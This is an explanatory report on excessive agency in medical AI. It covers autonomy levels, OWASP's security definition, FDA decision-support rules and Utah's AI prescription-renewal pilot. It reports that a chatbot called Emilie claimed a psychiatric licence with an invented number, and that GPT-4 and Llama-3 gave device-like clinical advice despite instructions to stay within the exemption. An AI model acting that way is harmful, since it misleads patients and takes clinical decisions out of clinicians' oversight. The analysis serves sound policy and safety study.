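# Excessive agency in medical AI: when generative models make decisions that belong to clinicians

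## What excessive agency means in medicine

Excessive agency, a term from software security, means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task justifies, so that its errors can become harmful actions. In medicine the term mostly concerns language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act, for example by sending a prescription to a pharmacy. Companies now build such systems to interview patients, recommend treatment, adjust doses and renew prescriptions. All of these tasks can involve clinical decisions, which are judgements about a particular patient's diagnosis, urgency, treatment or monitoring that the law has traditionally left to licensed clinicians.

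### One request at five levels of autonomy

A patient with high blood pressure has taken 10 mg of lisinopril a day for three years. The tablets run out next week, and the patient asks the clinic for more through its app. Renewing the prescription is routine, but it involves a decision. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium and harm a fetus, so someone has to consider when the patient last had a blood test, whether the patient might be pregnant, and whether the dose still controls the blood pressure. A clinic could divide this work between its staff and software in five ways.

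| Level of autonomy | What the software does | What the clinician does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Informs | Shows the last prescription, recent blood pressure readings and the latest potassium result | Decides, and writes the prescription |
| 2. Recommends | Adds a suggestion with reasons, such as a 90-day renewal at the same dose | Accepts or rejects the suggestion, and writes the prescription |
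| 3. Acts after approval | Fills in the prescription and holds it | Approves it, and only then does it go to the pharmacy |
| 4. Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Sends the prescription at once | Reads it later, perhaps that evening, and can cancel it |
| 5. Acts with no review of the individual case | Sends the prescription at once | Sees this patient's case only if the software hands it over (escalation) |

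Levels 1 and 2 are decision support, in which the software informs or advises and a clinician decides. At level 3 the software prepares the renewal, but a clinician must approve it before it takes effect. From level 4 onwards the renewal is an autonomous clinical action, meaning a clinical decision that takes effect before any clinician has reviewed it. A doctor who notices a high potassium result at level 3 can stop the prescription, but at level 4 the patient may already have taken the tablets.

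The same model could do the work in every row. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes this point about agents in general, using a five-level scale based on the user's role. It describes one example agent handling the same request at each level, with the model's capability held constant, and treats autonomy as a design decision that need not depend on capability. If that is right, moving a clinic from level 3 to level 5 is a choice someone has to make, and a better model is not in itself a reason to make it.

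Medical researchers have their own scales, such as the three levels proposed in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026). At the lowest level, a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, the agent breaks down tasks and calls tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At the highest level, the agent runs a whole workflow, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up, and escalates only exceptions. This scale has no separate level for review after the agent has acted, so five levels are more useful for a case like the lisinopril renewal.

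According to the same paper, no current system fully reaches the top level. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) similarly found through interviews that most of what vendors sell to hospitals as agents is tightly bounded assistance that leaves judgement to humans. One participant said "we don't like autonomy here". Another knew of only one language-model system approved as a medical device in the European Union, a question-answering tool that works under direct clinician oversight. But a whole clinical workflow is a demanding standard, and software can reach level 5 for one narrow task, such as renewing a prescription, long before it can run a radiology department.

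### The security definition

The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that "enables damaging actions" in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs from a language model, whatever made the model malfunction. The cause may be a fact the model invented, instructions someone planted in a document the model reads (prompt injection), or an ambiguous message from a patient, such as "I've been taking two", which could mean two tablets a day or two different drugs. The definition is about the harm that the surrounding system lets such a mistake cause.

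OWASP names three root causes, and the lisinopril agent could suffer from any of them.

- Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools it does not need. The clinic wants software that reissues existing prescriptions, but the plug-in it buys can also start new drugs and change doses. A misread message can now double the patient's dose.
- Excessive permissions means that the agent's tools reach further into other systems than the task requires. The agent needs the record of the patient who is asking. If it logs in through an account that can read and change every record in the clinic, a confusion between two patients with the same name can alter the wrong person's treatment.
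- Excessive autonomy means that the system takes high-impact actions without independent checking or approval. The agent sends the renewal even though the last potassium result was high, and nobody has to confirm it.

Developers can address these causes by removing unneeded functions, narrowing permissions, and requiring a human to approve high-impact actions beforehand. OWASP also advises them to have the downstream system, rather than the model, check whether an action is authorised. In the clinic, the prescribing system would reject any dose that differs from the last one a doctor signed, however confidently the model's request is worded.

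The OWASP entry lists logging and monitoring separately, as measures that limit the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it. On the scale above, approval at level 3 is prevention in OWASP's terms. Review at level 4 is closer to monitoring, since it can shorten the harm from a bad renewal but cannot stop the renewal from going out.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026, but the substance of the entry has hardly changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports the same definition and three root causes, and the security firm Citadelo's comparison, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), found little change in the recommended remedies. The entry now refers readers to a separate OWASP list for agents, first published in December 2025.

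The rank did change, from sixth to third. OWASP combined a vote among practitioners, which carried three-quarters of the weight, with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Votes and incidents both supported the rise, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, another security firm. The new rank is decent evidence that agents in general do damage through their tools. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in clinics, because the databases record software flaws rather than injuries to patients.

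### What the security definition leaves out

Suppose the clinic removes all the software's tools, so that it can no longer open a record or send a prescription and can only write text. Judged by OWASP's root causes, it has little agency left to be excessive. The patient feels dizzy and asks the chatbot whether to keep taking lisinopril. The chatbot advises stopping until the next appointment, and the patient stops. Although the software only wrote text, a clinical decision has taken effect without a clinician's review, which is in effect level 5.

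The same sentence on a doctor's screen would be level 2 if the doctor checks it. A doctor with forty messages to clear may not check it, and may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Researchers have tested for this bias in doctors who use language models. The level therefore depends less on the product's label than on who reads the output and whether that reader can check it and does.

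OWASP covers harmful text in a separate entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. The entry includes false or misleading output that appears credible, as well as overreliance, which OWASP defines as excessive trust in such output without verification. In one scenario, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without ensuring that it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and the company loses in court, with no attacker involved. The entry rose from ninth place to seventh in the 2026 edition, and Infosecurity Magazine describes a wider definition that includes output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Practitioners had voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap between the two rankings that Invicti reports.

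The security literature covers harmful text, but only as misinformation, and a correct answer is not misinformation. The advice to stop lisinopril might have been medically sound, but the software would still have made a decision that belongs to a clinician, and neither OWASP entry has a term for that.

The security definition also does not cover scope of practice, the set of acts that the law lets a licensed professional perform. Permissions in OWASP's sense are technical. A hospital's IT department can permit a software account to send prescriptions, and that permission is not excessive if the account's task is to send them. But the IT department cannot decide who may legally prescribe. An agent can therefore stay within its permissions and still do something that only a doctor or another licensed prescriber may do.

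A lawsuit in Pennsylvania shows that a chatbot can claim a doctor's authority without needing extra tools or permissions. The state's complaint concerns a chatbot character called Emilie. When an investigator posed as a patient with depression, Emilie claimed a licence to practise psychiatry, supplied an invented licence number, and described prescribing medication as "within my remit as a Doctor", according to Security Boulevard's *Is My Robot Licensed to Practice Medicine?* (2026). None of this required a link to a pharmacy, so an engineer checking Emilie for unnecessary tools and loose permissions could have found nothing wrong. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Chatbots Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), reads the Pennsylvania statute as broad enough that a platform may break it merely by holding itself out as authorised to practise medicine, even if it delivers no care.

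### Competence, authority and responsibility

Arguments about medical AI often conflate whether the system is competent, whether anyone has authorised it to make the decision, and whether anyone is accountable for the result. These questions seldom need to be separated for a human doctor, because licensing links them. A doctor passes examinations and trains under supervision, receives permission to perform certain acts, and can lose the licence or be held liable in court for performing them badly.

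Software can easily have competence, legal authority or clear accountability without the other two, and passing a medical exam is evidence only of competence. A model might judge lisinopril renewals as well as any doctor but have no legal authority to issue them. A state might authorise a system whose error rate nobody has measured. A competent, authorised system might also harm a patient with nobody clearly accountable, because one company built the underlying model, another adapted it, and a third supplied the plug-in that sent the prescription.

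*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, since models that excel at test questions may still make things up, agree too readily with the user, or vary unpredictably in real settings. For the lisinopril agent, the relevant evidence would come from renewals, such as how often it misses an overdue blood test or gives way to a patient who insists the test is unnecessary.

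*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing the software itself, on the model of clinical licensing, which would tie the three questions together again. A system would pass tests for defined competencies and then serve a supervised pilot, similar to a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A digital board could put it on probation, demand changes or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, but liability would move to the developer where the system has more autonomy, as it might in lower-risk work. The University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute summarises the scheme in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*

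The scheme is attractive because it sets autonomy separately for each function, so a system might have level 5 autonomy for renewing lisinopril and level 2 for starting it. Its weak point is probably the analogy with disciplining doctors. Losing a licence deters doctors because it ends their livelihood, but a model has no livelihood, so the deterrent has to apply to the company behind it.

### Why US law divides the field

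American law splits responsibility for medicine between the states and the federal government. The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and the states use theirs to license and discipline medical practitioners. Congress regulates products through its power over interstate commerce, which is the basis for the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight of medical devices. A medical device is, roughly, a product, including some software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress wrote the boundary between the two roles into federal law in 1997. Under the United States Code's section *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the federal food, drug and device statute limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient. This division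 works well as long as the product and the practitioner are easy to tell apart. For example, the FDA reviews a blood pressure monitor, and the state licenses the doctor who acts on the reading.

Software that renews prescriptions is hard to classify because it is a product that does a practitioner's work. Under the Utah Code, for example, an individual who prescribes for any human ailment "by any means or instrumentality" is practicing medicine. At level 3, the software looks like the instrument of the doctor who approves the renewal, but at level 5 it is debatable whether any individual has prescribed the drug.

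Neither regulator is well equipped for this. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* points out that state medical boards have neither the structure nor the mandate to review software developed by non-physicians. The FDA does review software, but Bressman argues that its device framework suits narrow tools, such as a program that reads CT scans, better than a model that can interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients. As of April 2026 the agency had not authorised a single generative AI model, partly because federal law exempts decision support that meets four criteria. These gaps leave room for ad hoc arrangements. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own rules for a pilot of AI prescription renewals, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

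Under the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, an AI system could count as a practitioner who may prescribe a drug only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe that drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The bill had not left committee by April 2026. Its conditions address authority and, through the FDA's review, competence, but it does not specify who is accountable if the prescription is wrong.

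## The US legal test for decision support, applied to language models

Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a software function is not a medical device if it meets all four criteria below. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January that replaced a 6 January version, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not binding, but developers use it to predict which products the agency will pursue.

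1. **Inputs.** The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. **Information.** The maker intends the software to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
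3. **Recommendations.** The maker intends the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Independent review.** The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, and so not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

All four depend on what the maker intends. Regardless of that intent, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can withdraw the exemption from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

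### A doctor asks which drug to prescribe

Suppose the patient on lisinopril develops a dry cough, a common side effect, and the doctor asks a language model what to prescribe instead. The model can read the patient's diagnosis, age, recent blood pressure readings and last potassium result.

As long as the model reads only text like this, it probably meets the input criterion. The FDA treats a potassium level in the record, or a blood pressure result from a legally marketed device, as medical information and not as a signal. The model may not meet the criterion if the doctor attaches other kinds of data. An electrocardiogram (ECG) trace and the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor are both patterns, and even an ordinary photograph becomes a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. Many general models accept images, so a developer who wants the exemption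 would have to block them or treat image reading as a separate, regulated function. The FDA allows both kinds of function in one product, but they are much easier to separate in a program with menus than in a chat box.

The information criterion depends on where the answer comes from. The FDA is looking for guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and other material independently verified as accurate and reliable. A model that looks up the drug's approved label and the current hypertension guideline, and answers from them, has a decent case for meeting this criterion. A model that answers from its general training has a weaker case, because it was trained on message boards as well as journals and the doctor may be unable to trace its advice to an accepted source.

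Whether a reply meets the recommendation criterion depends on its form. The FDA accepts a list of options, including a ranked one, and gives the example of software that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a particular patient. "Consider losartan, amlodipine or a thiazide diuretic, in that order" would therefore pass, but "Switch to losartan" fails because it is a specific treatment output. A language model might give either reply to the same question at different times, and its developer cannot easily guarantee which.

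Independent review is probably the hardest criterion for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its label describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and the data behind it. The output should also flag missing information about the patient. One of the agency's examples suggests that the criterion can be strict. In it, the FDA counts as a device a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies but does not let the doctor open the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

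A language model can give a fluent reason for choosing losartan, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The developer's best reply is that the doctor can check a cited guideline directly. That seems fair for a routine blood pressure drug, when the guidelines are clear and the doctor has time. It is less convincing when a patient has an unusual combination of diseases, because there may be no guideline to check.

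A text-only tool that retrieves guidelines and lists options for non-urgent decisions could therefore plausibly qualify. A general chatbot sold for this purpose would be unlikely to. But makers of general chatbots mostly disclaim clinical use, and a product whose maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment may fall outside the device definition without having to meet the four criteria.

### A patient asks the same question

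If a patient types in the same facts and receives the same ranked list, the model fails the recommendation criterion because the reader is not a health care professional. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Better sources or more cautious wording cannot change this. One of the agency's examples is a program that helps people with diabetes calculate an insulin dose from their meals, blood glucose and planned exercise. It is a device partly because its user is a patient.

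The distinction fits the scale of autonomy. The same list counts as level 2 there when a doctor checks it, and in effect as level 5 when a patient acts on it alone.

The FDA does not regulate everything that meets the definition. For patient-facing software, the guidance refers developers to older policies on mobile apps and wellness products, under which the agency leaves some low-risk functions unregulated. The law firm Covington notes that drafts of the guidance from before 2022 would have done the same for some patient-facing decision support, but that the 2022 and 2026 versions do not. Covington also found nothing in the 2026 version about health chatbots or symptom checkers.

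Some critics want the FDA to apply the definition to chatbots now. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. Such products have a route to market. The FDA has cleared its first device with a patient-facing language model, made by UpDoc, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. But the agency has signalled that it will not intervene in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, so the definition alone does not reliably predict what it will enforce.

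### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a professional "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". The newer version drops this wording, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Instead, the FDA offers enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to apply its device rules, to software that gives one recommendation where "only one option is clinically appropriate", provided the software meets the other criteria.

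Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the recommendation criterion, so it is legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls such software potentially "non-device", which goes further than the FDA's text. The difference has little effect on a developer today, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need. That would be harder if it had reinterpreted the statute.

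The FDA illustrates the limits with pairs of similar products. The reasons in the last column are based on *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Fails independent review |
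| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Fails on inputs |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Fails independent review |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Produces the findings from the image itself | Fails on inputs |

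The cardiovascular example reverses the 2022 guidance, which treated any risk score for a specific disease as a reason to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that the new boundary is unclear. Software that makes a prediction for the next 24 hours is a device, and software that makes an open-ended prediction is not a priority for regulation, but a developer whose software predicts the next month has to guess how it will be treated.

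In the other main change, the FDA moved automation and time pressure from the recommendation criterion, where it considered them in 2022, to the independent review criterion. It reasons that a professional who must act urgently has no time to examine the basis for a recommendation. The version of 6 January still mentioned time-critical decisions under the recommendation criterion. The FDA deleted that reference on 29 January, but many of the examples at the end of the document still cite both criteria when a decision is urgent.

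The FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no alert appeared, and says that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only citation for the bias is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute.

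Gonzalez and Newberger think moving time pressure to the independent review criterion makes no practical difference, because software has to pass every criterion anyway. That is true for the statutory exemption, but the move clarifies the FDA's enforcement discretion. The FDA now overlooks a single recommendation that fails the recommendation criterion, but it makes no allowance for failing independent review. Because time pressure now falls under independent review, a model that advises one drug for a suspected stroke clearly gets no benefit from the new policy.

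### Whether the change was wise

The FDA's 2022 guidance could force developers to include inappropriate options in their software's recommendations. For example, penicillin is the only recommended treatment for syphilis in pregnancy, so software would have had to list drugs the doctor should not use in order to qualify for the exemption. Covington says the 2022 approach seemed to require a list of options in every scenario, which made it hard to follow both the FDA's reading of the law and good clinical practice. Sidley, another law firm, argued in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is far more likely than the others. It also reported that the FDA regarded even "do nothing" as a specific recommendation. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency to let exempt software recommend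 a single diagnosis or treatment, according to MedTech Dive.

These are good arguments against compulsory lists. A list does not guarantee careful thought either, because a hurried doctor can simply take the top item.

The main objection to the new policy is that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) warns that developers will decide when a single recommendation is justified, and that commercial pressure will lead them to interpret the term generously. It also argues that "influence is harder to regulate than responsibility", and warns that authority will shift to the software while the physician remains liable. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes a similar concern, that a language model could make a wrong recommendation and the clinician could miss the error.

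The phrase can be read in two ways in the lisinopril case. Losartan, amlodipine and a thiazide could all be reasonable replacements, so a model that names only losartan should fall outside the policy. But the FDA's own examples include software that recommends one specific antibiotic, even though doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from. A developer could cite that example to defend the losartan answer.

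The problem is worse for language models than for older software. A company that writes a fixed rule for syphilis in pregnancy can establish beforehand that there is only one appropriate drug, and an inspector can check the rule. A language model determines in each conversation whether to offer one option or several. Whether any alternative is worth mentioning is a clinical judgement, and under this policy the model often makes it.

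FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revised guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, but it mentions AI only in passing, as one technique that a label might describe. Covington lists chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals among the products whose status the guidance leaves unresolved. The agency also issued the revision without asking for public comment beforehand. Gonzalez and Newberger generally think the FDA has been too cautious about low-risk software, but even they ask whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety. Goodman and Morgan (2026) conclude in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that research has to keep pace with deployment.

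### Models told to stay within the exemption

Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether a developer could keep a language model within the exemption by instructing it to give only the kind of advice the exemption allows. Their paper, *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in March 2025 and covered two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Weissman described the work in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

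The researchers wrote simulated cases in which a clinician enters patient information, asks for advice, and asks again as the situation develops. They gave the models one or several examples, based on the FDA's guidance, of replies that would keep software outside the device definition. They ran every combination of inputs five times, because a language model can answer the same question differently, and measured how often the output counted as device-like.

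Both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, despite the examples. They did so most often in emergencies, where the FDA's position is strictest. Some of the emergency advice was suitable for any bystander to follow, such as calling an ambulance, performing CPR after a cardiac arrest or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Other advice was suitable only for trained staff. In one cardiac case, both models recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 also suggested placing an intravenous catheter.

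The experiment suggests that instructions and examples were too weak to keep these models within the exemption. It does not prove that GPT-4 was an illegal device, because legal status depends on the maker's intention and the researchers measured output. They also used the guidance then in force, which was stricter about single recommendations. Some of the advice they counted as device-like in routine cases might now qualify for enforcement discretion, but the emergency advice would not.

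Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones follow instructions better, so repeating the experiment might well give different results. The later tests bear on the exemption only indirectly. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports a comparison of 21 general models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 29 published cases. The researchers revealed each case in stages, from basic facts and symptoms to examination findings and laboratory results. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but every one failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Because the exemption favours lists of options, a developer could make such a model look compliant by asking it for alternatives, but the doctor would then receive its least reliable output.

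Newer models are also less likely to warn users. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) looked for medical disclaimers in answers to 500 medical questions and in interpretations of 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images. The share of language-model outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A disclaimer would not satisfy the independent review criterion, because it gives the doctor nothing to check. But without one, the output looks more like a clinical opinion, whatever intended use the maker states in its terms.

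### Beyond the exemption: one device, one question

Software that fails the criteria can still reach patients if its maker shows the FDA that it is safe and effective. The clearest precedent for autonomy is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. A primary care clinic can use its result without a specialist reading the images.

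IDx-DR analyses images, so it could not meet the input criterion. Its makers instead tested it in a trial with performance targets they had discussed with the FDA. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. An independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from higher-quality images taken by expert photographers. The developers locked the system before the trial began so that it could not change during testing.

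The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detected) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity (the share of the others it cleared) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. It obtained good enough images to give a result for 96.1% of participants with a reference diagnosis. Abràmoff founded the company behind the device, but the independent reference and the targets set in advance make the result fairly reliable. The device has also performed reasonably well elsewhere. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study with a sensitivity of 79% to 91% and a specificity of 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard.

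The screening result is at level 5 on the scale of autonomy. If IDx-DR clears a patient, no clinician has to look at the photographs, and the 25 patients it missed in the trial could have waited a year for their next check. If it detects disease, an eye specialist examines the patient before any treatment, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit but not directly to an unnecessary procedure.

The FDA could accept this much autonomy because the system is always used to determine whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. Its only possible results are yes, no, or that the images are not good enough. It was not designed to detect other eye diseases, so in the trial it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

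A language model has no such boundary. A doctor who asks about lisinopril can then ask about a child's fever or a suspicious mole, and the model will usually answer. A trial of its blood pressure advice would provide little evidence about the quality of those other answers. Weissman suggests that regulators could look for better ways to constrain a model to its authorised use, create a new kind of authorisation for general decision support, or treat models differently depending on whether clinicians or bystanders use them. He thinks a general authorisation would probably be easier than holding a model to a single use, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across so broad a scope.

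The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2024 and November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA paper would rate risk by the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output and by the software's level of activity. The activity levels are non-directive output, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and full autonomy. They are close to the five levels used in this report, but "supervision" could mean either approval beforehand or review afterwards, and the difference would matter for a patient with a high potassium result.

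The paper also suggests a competency-based evaluation modelled on medical training and licensing. Developers would first test a model's knowledge and safety on standard benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical conditions, for example by running it silently alongside doctors or having clinicians judge its answers. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, whereas most of the evidence for IDx-DR was gathered before it went on sale.

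Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that none of this settles which language models are devices. The comment period for the FDA's discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. After the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the key guidance took years to appear, and in the meantime developers had to infer the agency's policy from the products it authorised.

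## Utah's pilot of prescription renewal by AI

In January 2026 Utah launched a trial in which software made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, handles requests to renew prescriptions. Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39. The trial is part of a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends specific rules for a supervised trial. Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) in 2024 to run the sandbox. The Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, must also sign any waiver of a medical rule.

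The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. It is in force despite the word "draft", and the two agencies and Doctronic signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It lists 192 drugs that the software may renew, including lisinopril, so the patient whose tablets run out next week could apply.

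### One renewal, step by step

1. Doctronic tells the patient that the conversation is with generative AI, how it will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. The patient has to acknowledge this before going on.
2. The patient opens a free account, and an identity-checking company such as CLEAR or ID.me confirms who the patient is.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and compares the name with the confirmed identity. If this fails, the request ends and the patient gets an email address for technical support.
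4. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If a doctor has since raised the dose to 20 mg, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
5. The chatbot carries out a medical assessment in eight parts. It covers the exact drug and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, interactions with other medicines, recent changes in health, allergies, and current symptoms.
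6. The system applies clinical guidelines, and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.

An approved renewal reaches the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

When checking for recent changes in health, the chatbot should also find out whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests, such as the potassium test. A patient may well remember having blood taken but not know that the result was high. Surescripts cannot supply the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes it as a "fill record", in contrast to the "clinical narrative" of a full health record, which may include laboratory results, blood pressure readings and a recent pregnancy.

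The agreement rules out controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to a treatment plan, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. These limits avoid what OWASP calls excessive functionality. Many of the drugs eligible for renewal are low-risk, such as vitamin C and hay fever tablets, but others are riskier, including blood thinners, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The list also includes donepezil, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although a patient with dementia may be unable to answer the chatbot's questions reliably.

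### What Utah waived

Utah law forbids practising medicine without a licence, and the software is not licensed. The Division of Professional Licensing therefore agreed not to act against Doctronic for renewals that the software authorises within the agreement's terms. It also relaxed the telehealth rules for Doctronic, so the chatbot's questions count as taking the patient's history and the company does not have to keep medical records for patients as other telehealth providers must. Doctronic does have to log every decision the system makes.

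Each renewal still carries a licensed doctor's name. The division promised not to discipline that doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct, as long as the doctor relied on the AI, acted only as the named prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. Under this wording, a doctor who called the patient to ask about the potassium test would lose the protection, so the waiver gives doctors a reason to avoid getting involved.

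The state now describes the arrangement differently. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the named doctor as the practitioner accountable for every order, and say the licensing standards for such doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement's protection for the named doctor, which is not among the changes to Doctronic's contract listed on the same page.

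The waiver covers only state enforcement. Patients can still sue, and federal and privacy laws still apply. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

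In its May memo, the AI office objected to two parts of Doctronic's terms of service: a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. By October, according to the state's FAQ, Utah prohibited participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and required them to insure against AI-related malpractice or cover the risk themselves.

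### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three steps.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Level of autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | 3 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 4 |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | 5 for renewals outside the sample |

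Under its agreement with Utah, Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the AI, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and how satisfied patients are. The agreement doesn't set a required level for any of these measures. It also treats the share of requests the AI approves as a benchmark, although a high share could reflect either good judgement or carelessness.

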